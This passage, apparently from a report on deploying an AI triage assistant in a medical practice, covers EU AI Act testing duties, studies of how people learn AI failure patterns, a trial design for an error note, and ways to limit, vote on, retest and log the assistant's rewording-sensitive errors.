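The model's developer publishes less than Articles 13 and 14 will require for the nurse's assistant. This doesn't mean the developer is hiding anything, because the duties in those articles fall on the maker of the high-risk system, which is often a different company. The Act's separate rules for the most capable general-purpose models, which have applied since August 2025, explicitly require adversarial testing but not tests of ordinary rewording. System cards that concentrate on attacks therefore match the law fairly well.

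There are also good reasons for that emphasis. A successful jailbreak can spread within hours to thousands of users, some of whom may want help with a weapon. The harm from an ordinary rewording depends on the task. It matters little if a missing comma changes a film recommendation, but the same sensitivity in triage could delay treatment for a heart attack. The developer of a general-purpose model can't know every form, instruction and group of users that its customers will combine with the model.

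A developer can still measure a good deal in advance. Kelly and colleagues' exam required only 2,176 answers per model, a small job for a company that runs dozens of evaluations before each release. Results from a test like this in every system card would help deployers compare models and see whether an update had made one less steady. The test wouldn't reveal the fault in entry 7, because general questions don't include the practice's instruction or reflect the way its patients type.

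| Who | What they can test | What they can't know |
|---|---|---|
| Developer of the general-purpose model | Repeats, typing errors, paraphrases and altered tool data on general tasks, for every new version | Each customer's instruction, users and stakes |
| Maker of the triage product | Clinically checked rewordings across several practices, at the settings the product uses | The local form, local dialects and later changes at each practice |
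| The practice | Its own old messages, in its own form and with its own instruction | Why the model fails, or when the developer will change it, unless someone tells it |

The product's maker is best placed to do most of the work because it can spread the cost of clinicians over many customers. The 2026 amendments also extend the Act's rules on testing under real-world conditions, with safeguards, to AI in medical devices and other Annex I products. A maker could then collect messages from real patients instead of relying on simulated patients, whose language is unnaturally polite.

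The amendments may also help a practice that wants to know whether its assistant treats ethnic groups differently because of their dialect. To check this on real messages, the practice might need data on patients' ethnicity, which data-protection law treats as especially sensitive. The amended Act lets deployers process such data in exceptional cases to detect harmful bias, but only if other data, including synthetic data, aren't enough to detect it. The practice should therefore start with the dialect rewordings it already has, because they are synthetic and don't require data on anyone's ethnicity.

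Until the high-risk duties apply, a deployer can ask for much of this information by contract. The practice could require its supplier to provide the flip rate on a set of clinically checked messages, the rate for identical repeats, and example pairs for every known fault. It should also ask for notice before the underlying model changes, or entry 7 could lapse without the practice noticing.

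## Whether the record improves the human partner's judgement

Article 14 assumes that a nurse who understands the assistant's limits will override it at the right moments. She decides when to do so using a mental model, her own picture of what the assistant gets right and wrong. If she believes it handles chest pain well, she will leave a chest message marked "routine" until the afternoon. The note about missing punctuation is meant to correct that picture. Researchers have tested similar notes, but theirs described types of case that an AI handles badly, not changes of wording that alter its answer.

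### How people learn where a system fails

People can learn a system's weak spots from experience if its errors follow a simple rule. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond Accuracy: The Role of Mental Models in Human-AI Team Performance*, had online workers play a game in which an AI called Marvin judged whether objects on an assembly line were defective. The workers couldn't judge the objects themselves. They could accept Marvin's verdict, which earned 4 cents if it was right and cost 16 cents if it was wrong, or press a button that gave the right answer but earned nothing. Accepting paid off only where Marvin was right more than 80% of the time.

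In one version, Marvin failed only on small circles. One worker first learned to distrust small red circles, then lost money on small blue ones, and realised only after about 45 rounds that colour was irrelevant. Workers earned less when the rule for Marvin's failures had two parts, such as "red squares or small circles", and when the objects had more visible features.

Irregular errors were much harder to learn. When Marvin failed on 70% or 85% of the objects covered by the rule and never on the others, workers still improved with practice. When it failed on 85% of the covered objects and 15% of the others, the share of workers who made the better choice stayed close to half. The best strategy was still to follow the rule, since accepting Marvin's verdict on the other objects earned 1 cent on average (0.85 × 4 − 0.15 × 16), but the scattered errors made the pattern hard to see. The results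 probably overstate people's ability to learn, because Bansal and colleagues excluded the lowest-scoring quarter of workers.

The nurse has a harder task than these workers. The rule in entry 7 only partly predicts the assistant's errors, because the assistant marked a few urgent messages as routine even when they had punctuation, and it usually gets urgent messages without punctuation right. The workers also saw the result after every object, whereas the nurse may learn days later, or never, that a patient needed a faster reply.

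People also draw conclusions from single answers. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) asked people how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, then showed them how the model had answered a different question and let them revise their estimate. Most randomly chosen pairs of questions changed nobody's mind, so the researchers focused on pairs that were likely to. They collected 18,972 judgements on questions from 79 tasks.

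Some of these inferences would be sensible about a person but fail for a model. In one example, Llama-2-70B correctly worked out which position a footballer was playing after her teammates had swapped places. People who saw this became more confident that it could solve a very similarly worded problem, but it got that one wrong. If the nurse saw the assistant correctly mark a message about chest tightness as urgent, she would probably also expect it to handle similarly worded messages correctly, which is unsafe to assume of a brittle system.

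Vafa and colleagues point out that a more capable model can be less useful if its user overestimates what it can do. Suppose one model can do only arithmetic, and its user knows this. A second can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus, and its user assumes it can do all three. If each user asks equal numbers of each kind of question they trust their model to answer, the first model answers 100% correctly and the second answers 67% correctly.

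The evidence that this happens with real models is weaker. Vafa and colleagues scored eight models on how well their answers matched people's expectations. GPT-4 scored highest when both kinds of mistake counted equally. It scored lowest when errors were so serious that a user would want to be 99% sure that an answer was right, but the eight scores then ranged only from 0.379 to 0.392. The researchers estimated people's expectations using a program trained on their survey, and all the models are now old.

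When people see a system fail, they seem to respond more to the number of errors than to the type. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 American adults ten attempts by an AI tool to draw diagrams from written instructions. One, three or five attempts failed, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex ones. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves and earn 50 cents if it succeeded.

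The average bid was 27 cents after one failure, 24 after three and 21 after five. It was 23 cents when the tool had failed on easy diagrams and 25 when it had failed on hard ones, a difference that could be random. If people bid what the chance was worth to them, an average bid of 27 cents means they expected success 54% of the time, and 21 cents means 42%. Their confidence would then have fallen by only 12 percentage points when the success rate they had seen fell from 90% to 50%. But bids also reflect people's caution about losing money and doubts about their own instructions.

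Seeing a few mistakes might therefore make the nurse slightly warier of the assistant in general, but she would still not know which messages to open. Anthis and colleagues leave telling people the pattern of errors to future work. *Navigating AI Errors* (2026) notes that little research has compared error patterns.

### Notes about types of case

Cabrera and colleagues did tell people the pattern in the AI's errors. They recruited 225 online workers, 25 for each combination of three tasks and three conditions, and later excluded 16, mostly for failing an attention check. Each participant labelled 30 items either alone, with an AI's answers, or with an AI's answers and notes about its weak spots.

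The researchers simulated the AI so that they could control its errors. It was right on 19 of 20 ordinary items but only two of five in one difficult group and one of five in another. In the third condition, a note beside each of these ten difficult items stated, for example, that the model was 20% accurate for this type. The researchers told everyone who saw the AI's answers that it was 90% accurate overall, although it was right on only 22 of the 30 items (73%).

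| | Hotel reviews | Satellite images | Birds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Decide whether a review is genuine or fake | Choose among ten types of scene | Choose among ten species |
| Items with a note | Reviews under 50 words; reviews with more than three exclamation marks | Clouds and glaciers; meadows and golf courses | Two kinds of wren; two kinds of woodpecker |
| Accuracy with AI and notes, compared with no AI | Higher | No significant difference | Higher |
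| Accuracy with AI and notes, compared with AI alone | No significant difference | No significant difference | No significant difference overall, but higher on woodpeckers |

People with both the AI and the notes beat unaided people by 6 to 22 percentage points on the reviews and by 0 to 16 on the birds (95% intervals). On the satellite images, unaided people were right about 90% of the time and the AI was less accurate, so it could help them little. But giving people the notes as well as the AI produced no significant overall gain over the AI alone on any of the three tasks. With about 25 people per group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit, so it doesn't establish how much the notes contributed.

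The woodpeckers provide the clearest evidence that the notes help. People who saw only the AI's answers did worse on these birds than people without AI, because they accepted its mistakes. Those who also saw the notes did significantly better than those who saw only the answers. But woodpeckers were one of six difficult groups, and the notes made no significant difference on the other five.

In the review task, people who saw the notes did no better on the difficult reviews than anyone else, possibly because they didn't know how to use the notes. There were only two possible answers, so anyone who always chose the opposite of the AI's answer when a note appeared would have been right on seven of the ten difficult reviews, whereas unaided people were right on 56% of all reviews. Cabrera and colleagues suspect the notes weren't actionable enough. The nurse's note avoids this problem because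 it includes an instruction to open the message, and she knows how to judge the message's urgency once she has read it.

### More reliance where there is no note

Cabrera and colleagues attribute part of the gain to the items without a note. They argue that people relied more on the AI for these items because its errors seemed confined to a few known types. The evidence is tentative, since people with notes did not differ significantly on these items from people who saw only the AI's answers. Relying more on the AI here was a good thing in the experiment, because it was right on 95% of these items.

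In the example used to calculate coverage, 170 of the practice's messages would have no note, but the assistant marked 28 of them wrongly, about one in six. If the nurse took the absence of a note as a sign that a mark was safe, she could miss more urgent messages among these 170 than the note helped her find.

The notes did not significantly change how much people trusted the AI, how helpful they found it or whether they wanted to use it again. The practice therefore can't judge its note by asking the nurse how much she trusts the assistant. She might trust it as much as before but open different messages, which would be a good result.

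People with notes also improved over the 30 items in the two tasks where they were more accurate than unaided people. The fitted trend was about 0.6 percentage points per item for the reviews and 0.3 for the birds. A trial of only a few minutes might therefore underestimate a note's value.

Entry 7 resembles these notes in that missing punctuation is as easy to see as an exclamation mark. But the experiment's notes described cases where the AI was usually wrong, whereas the assistant still marks about four in five urgent messages correctly when they lack punctuation. After opening ten such messages and finding nothing wrong, the nurse may decide that the note isn't worth her time. Her training could make her better than an online worker at spotting the AI's errors, or more confident that she doesn't need a note.

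The results do not apply to brittleness with no known trigger, because a note that can't identify which messages the nurse should open would be little more than a general warning.

### When a prediction misleads nurses

Morey, Rayo and Woods at Ohio State University studied people more like the practice's nurse. Their method, Joint Activity Testing, measures how well people and an AI perform together on cases where the AI does well, moderately or badly. They report results for each kind of case separately because a good average can hide rare but severe failures.

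*How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (AI Frontiers, 2025) is the researchers' own account of a study in which 450 nursing students and a dozen licensed nurses each reviewed ten past intensive-care cases and rated their concern for the patient on a scale up to 10. They worked without AI, with a predicted probability of an emergency, with annotations that highlighted relevant data, or with both.

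Participants distinguished emergencies from other cases 53% to 67% better than without AI when the predictions were most accurate, and 96% to 120% worse when they were most misleading. A loss of more than 100% means that participants rated emergencies lower than other cases on average. For example, if nurses without AI rated emergencies 3 points higher than other cases on average, after a 120% loss they would rate them 0.6 points lower.

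The nurses followed the algorithm's errors even in some cases that they handled easily on their own. The researchers' further analysis suggests that they did so because they couldn't reliably tell when it was wrong, not because they were lazy or deliberately leaving the decision to the AI.

Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) reports that people's performance collapsed even when the annotations did not support the AI's prediction. The prediction appeared as a solid red bar, which Rayo said "swept everything else away". The university also concludes that good AI performance and brief training aren't enough to make such a system safe.

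The study's annotations described the patient, not the algorithm's weak spots, so it did not test a behaviour record. Most participants were students, and the largest losses came from the most misleading predictions, so those losses do not show what happens on an average day. The study still gives the practice good reason to worry about how its screen looks. If "routine" appears in large green letters with the note in small print below, the nurse may open the message as instructed and still read it as routine. The practice could hide the mark on messages without punctuation until she has made her own judgement.

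### Ways to deliver the record

The simplest option is a banner stating that the assistant can make mistakes, but there is little evidence that such banners work. In *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) reviewed studies of how people respond to AI errors and found that general warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects. In one study, a standard warning that ChatGPT can make mistakes did not change how medical students used its diagnostic advice. Blanchard and colleagues consider information about where a system tends to fail more promising. They rely partly on Cabrera and colleagues' experiment, which they credit with improvements in all three tasks, although overall accuracy rose in only two.

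Training before use can help, at least when people have plenty of time to study the system's failures. *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (Druce, Niehaus and colleagues, 2021) describes a study from XAI, the explainable AI programme of the US defence research agency DARPA. People who already knew the computer game StarCraft II defended a base and could hand some of their soldiers to an AI helper. The researchers had built specific faults into the helpers. One failed whenever an enemy was in the bottom left of the map and the player had an odd number of soldiers.

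Participants played alone, then with the helper, and then again after studying explanations of its behaviour. An experimenter led them through a tutorial with examples of good and bad play, and had them read explanations aloud and say what each one meant. Afterwards, participants predicted the helper's failures better and scored higher. Some moved their own soldiers to lure enemies away from the part of the map where the helper failed. Druce and colleagues found no evidence of significant improvement without the explanations, but their article does not give the number of participants.

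Wrong ideas about the helper were hard to correct. Some participants dismissed it as terrible after a few failures, a much stronger reaction than the modest drop in bids that Anthis and colleagues measured. Others understood an explanation but rejected it because no human would fail in that way. The nurse may reject entry 7 for the same reason, since a missing comma would not make a human reader take a heart attack less seriously. A few real pairs of messages with different marks would probably convince her better than a description alone.

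The built-in faults also made the helper unusually easy to explain. In earlier work with the arcade game Amidar, Druce and colleagues could not produce sensible explanations of their AI player. It had memorised good moves for familiar situations, and its score fell sharply after small changes, such as marking part of the board as already visited. Its behaviour followed no rule that a training course could have taught people.

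The nurse sees a note beside the message when she needs it, so she doesn't have to remember it from a course. But she would see it on about 35 routine messages a day, most of them correctly marked, and might start to ignore it. The practice could show the note only on messages that also mention a symptom, but the tester would first have to check that this didn't leave out urgent ones.

The third option is to let the nurse try a second wording and see whether the mark changes. *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity on Trust* (Swoopes, Holloway and Glassman, 2025) describes a related experiment, in which people saw ten answers to the same question instead of one. The 19 participants, nearly all graduate students, did not differ significantly between conditions in their ratings of trust or workload, but such a small study could have detected only large effects. In interviews,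 some said they had used agreement between the answers as a cross-check, but one took the differences as a sign that the model knew more facts.

Agreement between answers can also mislead. One question was a logic puzzle that asked which of three girls has an elder brother. In one set of ten answers from GPT-4, eight began by naming Keira. The correct answer is Clarissa, so a participant who went with the majority would have been wrong.

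People seem to become more careful when they notice a contradiction. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), a participant thinking aloud while using ChatGPT said they trusted it less because it answered simple questions inconsistently. Blanchard and colleagues report that in the researchers' later controlled experiment, noticeable inconsistencies were associated with less reliance on wrong answers. Those inconsistencies were contradictory statements within a single response, so it is uncertain whether different marks for two wordings would have the same effect.

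Rewording a message by hand to check how the assistant sorts it makes little sense, because the nurse has to read the message first and can then judge its urgency herself. This kind of check would be more useful if the assistant were summarising a patient's long medical history, because trying a second instruction takes far less time than reading the whole record.

| Method | Best use at the practice | Main weakness |
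|---|---|---|
| General warning | Telling new staff that the assistant makes errors | Doesn't tell the nurse which messages to open |
| Training beforehand | Convincing the nurse that the fault is real, using pairs of messages | She may forget it, and a new model version can make it outdated |
| Note beside the message | Faults with a visible sign, such as missing punctuation | She may ignore it after many false alarms |
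| Second wording by hand | Demonstrations in training, and tasks that take long to check | Slower than reading a short message, and both outputs can be wrong |

The practice should probably combine the note with a short training session that includes a few pairs and a clear statement that most of the assistant's errors have no note. This is a reasonable guess from separate experiments, none of which compared these methods directly.

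### A small trial of the nurse's note

The practice could test its note on a simulated queue before using it with patients. The trial would need about 40 nurses or senior nursing students, so either several practices or the assistant's supplier would have to organise it. Each participant would get 80 old messages with scripted marks, and 20 minutes, which is not enough time to open them all. The queue would show each message's mark and first few words.

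| Messages in the queue | Without punctuation | With punctuation |
|---|---|---|
| Urgent, but marked routine | 6 | 6 |
| Correctly marked | 14 | 54 |

Half of the participants, chosen at random, see the nurse's note beside the 20 messages without punctuation. The other half see the sentence "The assistant can make mistakes" beside 20 messages chosen at random. Both groups see the same number of alerts, so any difference between them should come from the note's content and placement. No participant should see both versions, because people can't forget the punctuation rule once they have read it.

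Half of each group also has to see the first six of the 12 wrongly marked messages without punctuation and the other six with it, while the other half sees the reverse. Otherwise, the comparison might be skewed because one set describes more obvious emergencies. Everyone should hear beforehand that the assistant is right on about 85% of the messages (68 of 80), so that a false accuracy figure doesn't distort the results, as it might have in Cabrera and colleagues' experiment.

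The main result is the share of the six wrongly marked, unpunctuated messages that each participant moves to urgent. The share for the six punctuated ones is almost as important, because it would show whether the note makes people careless elsewhere. The trial should also measure how many routine messages participants wrongly move to urgent, because otherwise someone who moved every message would get a perfect score.

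Blanchard and colleagues recommend measuring separately whether people doubt an answer, check it, and rely on it. To measure checking, the software can record which messages a participant opens. To measure reliance, it can record which wrong marks they leave unchanged. To measure doubt, the tester can show each participant a dozen new messages at the end and ask which ones the assistant would probably get wrong.

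These measures help to explain a disappointing result. If participants open the messages but leave the wrong marks, the word "routine" may be influencing their judgement, and hiding it would be worth trying. If they can name the punctuation rule afterwards but didn't open the messages, they probably found the note too much work to follow or didn't believe it. Asking participants how well they did would be a poor substitute for these measures. AI Frontiers mentions a study by the research organisation METR in which software developers took 19% longer with AI tools but believed they had been 20% faster.

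The number of participants depends on the size of the effect. Let δ be the difference the trial should detect and σ the standard deviation of participants' scores. For an 80% chance of finding a real difference at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / δ²

Suppose participants find 40% of the wrongly marked messages without the note and 70% with it, so δ is 0.30. With six messages each, chance gives scores a standard deviation of about 0.20. If differences in skill add another 0.15, σ is √(0.20² + 0.15²) = 0.25, and n is about 11. Two groups of 20 would be more than enough, and could detect a difference of about 22 percentage points.

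A trial with 40 people would not be enough to rule out harm on the messages with punctuation, because it would probably miss a drop of 10 points there. Detecting a drop of that size would require about 98 people per group. The Ohio State researchers recruited their 450 students through a course activity, which would be a practical way to reach that number. Until a trial that large is run, a result of "no significant difference" on those messages should not reassure anyone.

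Participants will probably be more alert than usual, because the simulated queue contains more dangerous errors than a normal hour at the practice and they know that someone is watching. The tester should therefore invite the nurses who keep using the note to repeat the trial with new messages after four weeks. If they open fewer of the marked messages than the first time, they have begun to ignore the note, and the practice will need to show it less often or hide the assistant's mark instead.

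## Deciding whether and how to deploy

Even if a trial shows that the nurse's note works, the practice's managers must decide whether they can accept the errors that remain. They should write down their limits before they see any results. Otherwise, managers who have already paid for an assistant and then learn that it downgrades 18% of unpunctuated urgent messages to routine may easily persuade themselves that 20% was always a reasonable limit.

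Rabanser and colleagues suggest that an organisation could set minimum levels of consistency and safety that an agent must reach before moving from a sandboxed pilot, where its actions have no real effect, to live use. They compare this to aviation, where a system must meet certification requirements before it enters service. They give no figures, so each deployer has to choose its own.

| What the tester measures | Limit | If the assistant exceeds it |
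|---|---|---|
| Urgent messages about chest pain, stroke symptoms or suicidal thoughts that drop to routine in any wording | None in 300 messages | The nurse opens every such message, whatever its mark |
| Other urgent messages that drop to routine after rewording | 5%, at the upper end of the 95% interval | The nurse opens every message of the affected kind, or the practice doesn't use the assistant |
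| Routine messages that rise to urgent | 30 a day | The tester revises the instruction and starts again |

The second limit applies to the upper end of the interval because a system can do well on a small test by luck. If 4 of 200 urgent messages drop, the measured rate is 2%, but the true rate could be about 5%, so the assistant would be a borderline case. Entry 7 clearly fails, since even the lower end of its interval is 12%.

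A limit is also useless if the practice can't test it. Showing that the true rate is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 messages without a failure, and a small practice doesn't have 3,000 old messages about chest pain.

### Weighing flips by the harm they do

Suppose the practice tests two assistants on the same 1,000 messages. When the tester rewords the messages, assistant A changes 100 marks, raising 98 routine messages to urgent and dropping 2 urgent ones to routine. Assistant B changes only 30, raising 20 and dropping 10. Let w be how many times worse it is to miss an urgent message than to open a routine one unnecessarily. The total harm is 98 + 2w for A and 20 + 10w for B, so A is the better choice whenever w is above 9.75, even though its flip rate is more than three times as high. Most clinicians would presumably put w far above ten, but they should choose the value before they know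 which assistant it favours.

Rabanser and colleagues weight an agent's rule violations at 0.25, 0.5 or 1 for low, medium or high severity. To calculate a safety score, they multiply the share of tasks with a violation by the average weight of those violations, then subtract the result from 1. An agent that commits a low-severity violation on 4% of tasks and one that commits a high-severity violation on 1% both score 0.99. They acknowledge that averages hide rare disasters, so they leave safety out of their overall reliability score and treat any decline in it as a breach of a hard constraint. The practice's separate limit for chest pain, strokes and suicidal thoughts also keeps an average from hiding rare disasters.

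### Where nobody reviews the output

Rabanser and colleagues also recommend stricter requirements for more autonomous systems. They argue that an agent which succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable if it works alone.

Suppose 30 of the practice's 300 daily messages are urgent, or 7,500 a year over 250 working days, and the assistant marks 2% of these, or 150, as routine. If the nurse reads the routine pile every afternoon and catches nine in ten of them, 15 a year go unnoticed. If the assistant instead sent those patients an automatic reply and nobody read their messages, all 150 would go unnoticed. To reduce that to 15, the assistant's error rate would have to fall to 0.2%, and the tester would have to test it on about 1,500 urgent messages without a failure to show that it had.

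The nine-in-ten figure is the weak point of this calculation. Nursing students followed misleading predictions even in cases they could handle alone, so it is too optimistic for triage to say, as Rabanser and colleagues do, that an inconsistent suggestion is "merely annoying, not dangerous" when a person has to approve it. The practice should measure how many errors its nurse catches before it relies on her as a safeguard.

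Pan and colleagues advise limiting early use to tasks where a person confirms the output, and blocking irreversible actions until the controls have worked in real use. The assistant could therefore draft a reply to a patient but not send it.

### How a good score can mislead

If a supplier knows the test, it can raise the assistant's score without improving the assistant. Rabanser and colleagues warn that this could create a false sense of security, and that organisations might use good scores to justify deploying too early. They regard a reliability test as necessary but not sufficient for deployment.

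The same thing can happen without any intention to cheat. Sadrieh tested a training method that penalises a model for responding differently to different phrasings. It made two Llama models more consistent than any other method did on the kinds of task and phrasing used in training, but the advantage disappeared on new tasks. The practice should therefore keep some of its test messages secret from the supplier and replace them once the supplier has seen them.

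### Changing what the assistant reads

If the assistant doesn't meet a limit, the practice can try to remove the variation before it reaches the model. Patients could fill in a form with separate fields for the symptom, when it started and how bad it is. This takes more effort, and a worried parent may not find a field for "he's just not himself". The form also may not make the advice safer. In Harada's test, the model gave equally unsafe triage advice when it received the case as a list of attributes.

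Alternatively, a second model could rewrite every message in a standard style. This requires one more model call per message, and the rewriting model may lose or distort a detail. *Not All Queries Need Rewriting* (2026) found that rewriting search queries about finance made the results worse for 23.6% of queries when the model was told to preserve all technical terms and add no constraints, and for 42.4% when it could expand and clarify freely. Search is a different task from triage, but the comparison suggests that a rewriting model should have as little freedom as possible. The practice could also run both the original and the rewrite and keep the more urgent mark, but this would give the nurse more false alarms.

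A clarifying question works well when a fact is missing or doubtful, as with the financial clients who had given a wrong answer by mistake. It helps little with pure brittleness, because the patient who typed "chest been kinda tight" has already given the facts. The main drawback is delay. A patient having a heart attack may not reply for hours, so the message has to count as urgent until an answer arrives. The assistant may also fail to ask when it is confident in a wrong answer.

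### Taking a vote

The software could reword each message several times, mark each version, and use the majority mark. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) considers majority voting useful mainly for classification, where outputs are easy to compare. It proves that the result is stable if most voters are stable and agree with each other.

For the invented assistant whose behaviour on 200 messages we know exactly, a vote over all six wordings would correct the answers to the 47 messages that it gets wrong in only one wording, but would give wrong answers to the 7 that it gets right only in hasty typing. Accuracy would rise from an average of 81% to about 84.5%. This would take six times as many model calls plus the work of rewording each message, and no clinician would have checked the rewordings.

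Voting across rewordings of an instruction fails when the rewordings share a weakness. Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency* using OpenVLA, a model that controls a simulated robot arm and had learned only one instruction for each task.

| Instruction given to the robot | Success rate |
|---|---|
| The one from training | 85.6% |
| One paraphrase | 47.6% |
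| Three paraphrases, using the action closest to the others | 53.2% |
| One paraphrase sampled four times, chosen the same way | 58.0% |

Combining several outputs removed some of the chance variation, but it could not make up for the robot's unfamiliarity with all of the paraphrases. In a related model that the researchers timed, using four wordings also took almost three times as much computing as using one. One researcher later judged that 32% of the paraphrases had changed the task, although a model had approved them. The losses were similar on the rest. Language models were trained on far more varied wording than this robot, so a vote should help them more.

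Adding different models to the vote may not help much either. In *From Small to Large* (2026), twelve models answered medical questions, and their majority vote was right 88.0% of the time, compared with 88.3% for the best single model. The best committee, which the researchers could identify only in hindsight, reached 89.4%. They suggest consulting a second model only when the first is uncertain.

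### Training for stability

A deployer with access to the model can train it on varied wording. For Li and colleagues' robot, about an hour of extra training on paraphrased instructions eliminated the loss. The robot then scored 2 points higher with paraphrased instructions than it had with the original ones before the extra training. A model that received the same amount of extra training without paraphrases still lost 32 points when instructions were paraphrased.

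Sadrieh's results for language models are less encouraging. Training on several phrasings made his models more accurate but did not reliably make them more consistent on individual examples. The methods that resolve conflicts between phrasings did make his two small models more consistent, but they lost their advantage on two larger models. He trained those with LoRA, a technique that needs fewer computing resources because it adjusts only a small set of added parameters. The results may differ from the robot's because the robot had seen only one wording per task and so had much more to gain. Li and colleagues also measured average success, which can improve while individual cases still vary.

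One of Sadrieh's training runs took six to ten hours on up to four high-end processors, and the whole project used 3,000 processor hours. After training, the gap between a model's scores on the best and worst phrasings was still 34% to 57% of its average score. He did not test typing errors, which matter a lot to the practice. Training can also make a model consistently wrong. Sadrieh inspected six difficult examples, and in four of them a model trained with one method gave the same answer to every phrasing. At least one of those answers was wrong. The practice uses a commercial model, so it would depend on its supplier for any such training.

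### Sending unstable messages to the nurse

The checking rule for faults with no known trigger flags messages whose mark changes when they are reworded. It can also serve as a general safeguard. Suppose the practice applies it to a better assistant that marks 8% of messages wrongly. Out of 1,000 messages, the rule flags 100, of which 40 have the wrong mark. The nurse reviews all 100 and catches 30 of the 40 errors.

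| | Unstable messages | Stable messages | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |
| Wrong marks before review | 40 | 40 | 80 |
| Wrong marks after review | 10 | 40 | 50 |

The nurse averts 30 errors in 100 reviews. In 100 randomly chosen messages, she would find 8 errors on average and avert 6. At a minute per message, she spends about 3 minutes on each error she averts, compared with 17 for random checks. The practice also has to pay for at least one extra model call per message, and the calculation leaves out any of the 60 correct but unstable marks that she may overturn.

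The 40 stable errors never reach her, because consistency is no proof of correctness.

Real figures from another field are close to these. *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (Zhang, Gondara and Novikova, 2026) tested GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 on financial questions, mostly from professional exams, with ten kinds of variation. Across 23,170 observations, 8.7% of the answers were wrong. About 10% were unstable, and a third of those were wrong, compared with 6% of the stable ones. Setting the unstable answers aside cut the error rate by about a third, but 60% of all errors were among the stable answers. In 78% of those errors, the model gave the same wrong answer to every variation. One kind of variation reversed the question's meaning, so the figures don't measure brittleness alone.

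A second model would miss many of the same errors. On 4,264 items that both models answered, they shared 159 stable errors, compared with about 45 expected if they failed independently. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) found that models that reason before answering are wrong less often, but their wrong answers are more alike. Instability may therefore become a weaker warning sign as models improve.

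Zhang and colleagues recommend estimating the rate of stable errors on a small labelled sample before relying on such a filter. If clinicians labelled 200 of the practice's stable messages and disagreed with the assistant on 9, the estimated error rate would be 4.5%, with an interval of about 2% to 8%. The managers can then compare that rate with their limits.

The assistant's own confidence could replace the extra wordings. Rabanser and colleagues describe a system that handles the half of its cases it is most confident about and passes the rest to people. This works even if the stated percentages are inaccurate, as long as confidence is higher for right answers than for wrong ones. On GAIA, a benchmark of general tasks they used, models had not noticeably improved at separating right answers from wrong ones by confidence, and some of the most recent models had become worse.

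### Narrowing the use, or declining

The practice could keep the assistant away from messages it handles badly, such as those about babies, but the nurse would then have to read all of these herself. This works only if someone can identify in advance which kinds of message the assistant handles badly. Rabanser and colleagues point out that two models can be equally accurate even though one always fails on the same tasks and the other fails on different tasks each time, and that only the first is easy to guard against. The filter that picks out these messages can also be brittle. A program that looks for "chest pain" will miss "chset pain" and "a tight feeling when I climb stairs".

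Declining to deploy has risks too, because the practice continues with whatever it did before. Suppose that without the assistant, the nurse reads messages in order of arrival and an urgent one waits two hours on average. With the assistant, an urgent message waits 15 minutes if it is marked urgent and five hours if it is marked routine. If e is the share of urgent messages that the assistant marks routine, their average wait is 0.25(1 − e) + 5e hours, which is below two hours as long as e is below about 37%.

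An assistant that missed a third of urgent messages would therefore reduce the average wait, but it would still be unacceptable, because a five-hour delay can do far more than twenty times the harm of a 15-minute one. The managers need to compare how many patients wait dangerously long under each arrangement. If more would do so with the assistant, even with safeguards, the managers should decline it.

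### When the record lapses

The behaviour record covers only the version and users tested, so the practice needs one rule for a change of version and another for a change of users.

| Change | What the tester does |
|---|---|
| New model version | Runs the whole test set before the nurse sees any marks from the new version |
| New instruction or web form | Runs 40 messages after each draft, and the whole set on the final one |
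| New group of patients | Collects and tests messages from that group, while the nurse opens all of them |
| No known change | Runs 20 fixed messages every Monday and the whole set every six months |

A new version needs the full test even if it is better on average. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, studied updates of open models with seven to nine billion parameters. On one set of programming problems, the old versions solved between 43 and 125, and each new version failed 10 to 17 of those its predecessor had solved. No single warning sign, such as low confidence, was best at predicting these losses across all tasks and updates. Sheng and Lu suggest sending risky cases to a person or back to the old version. But their warning signs require access to a model's internal values, which commercial services rarely provide,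 and a supplier may withdraw the old version.

*Alteron* (Hossain, Chowdhury and Fuad, 2026) presents a tool that automates such a retest for programs that classify text. The tool builds the test set once, stores it with a digital fingerprint that reveals any later change, and saves the last accepted version's answers. It then runs the new version on the same texts and compares how often each version satisfies each expected relation. If the rate for any relation falls by more than a preset amount, the tool blocks the release or issues a warning, depending on the severity the developers assigned to that relation.

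In a pilot with small classifiers, retraining raised one model's accuracy from 46% to 73%, but the share of cases in which its answer stayed the same when the spacing changed fell from 69% to 45%. The tool calculates that share only from texts that both versions classify correctly in their original form, so that a change in accuracy doesn't distort the result. This excludes original messages that only the old version classifies correctly, so the practice should list those as well.

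A retest takes much less work than the first test because the clinicians have already checked the wordings. But new patients may send messages unlike any in the test set. If the practice takes over a neighbouring one with many Polish-speaking patients, the tester needs new messages and a clinician who can read them, even though the assistant hasn't changed.

### A log of surprises

The test will miss some faults, so the nurse needs an easy way to report marks that surprise her. Reliability engineers call the full procedure a failure reporting, analysis and corrective action system. Pan and colleagues want each report to include the system's version, the severity, the corrective action and how much the system has been used.

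| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Date and version | 14 January 2027, assistant 2.3 |
| Message | "baby not himself since jabs wont wake for feeds" |
| Mark | Routine |
| What happened | The nurse opened it after three hours and sent the family to hospital. The baby recovered. |
| Severity | Could have been fatal |
| Messages that week | 1,480 |
| Follow-up test | Routine in four of six wordings |
| Action | The nurse opens every message about a baby under three months. The tester adds an entry to the behaviour record and the six wordings to the test set. |

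The nurse should report near misses as well. Rabanser and colleagues give the example of an airline agent that skips an identity check for a caller who turns out to be the real customer. Nobody is harmed, but the next caller might be an impostor.

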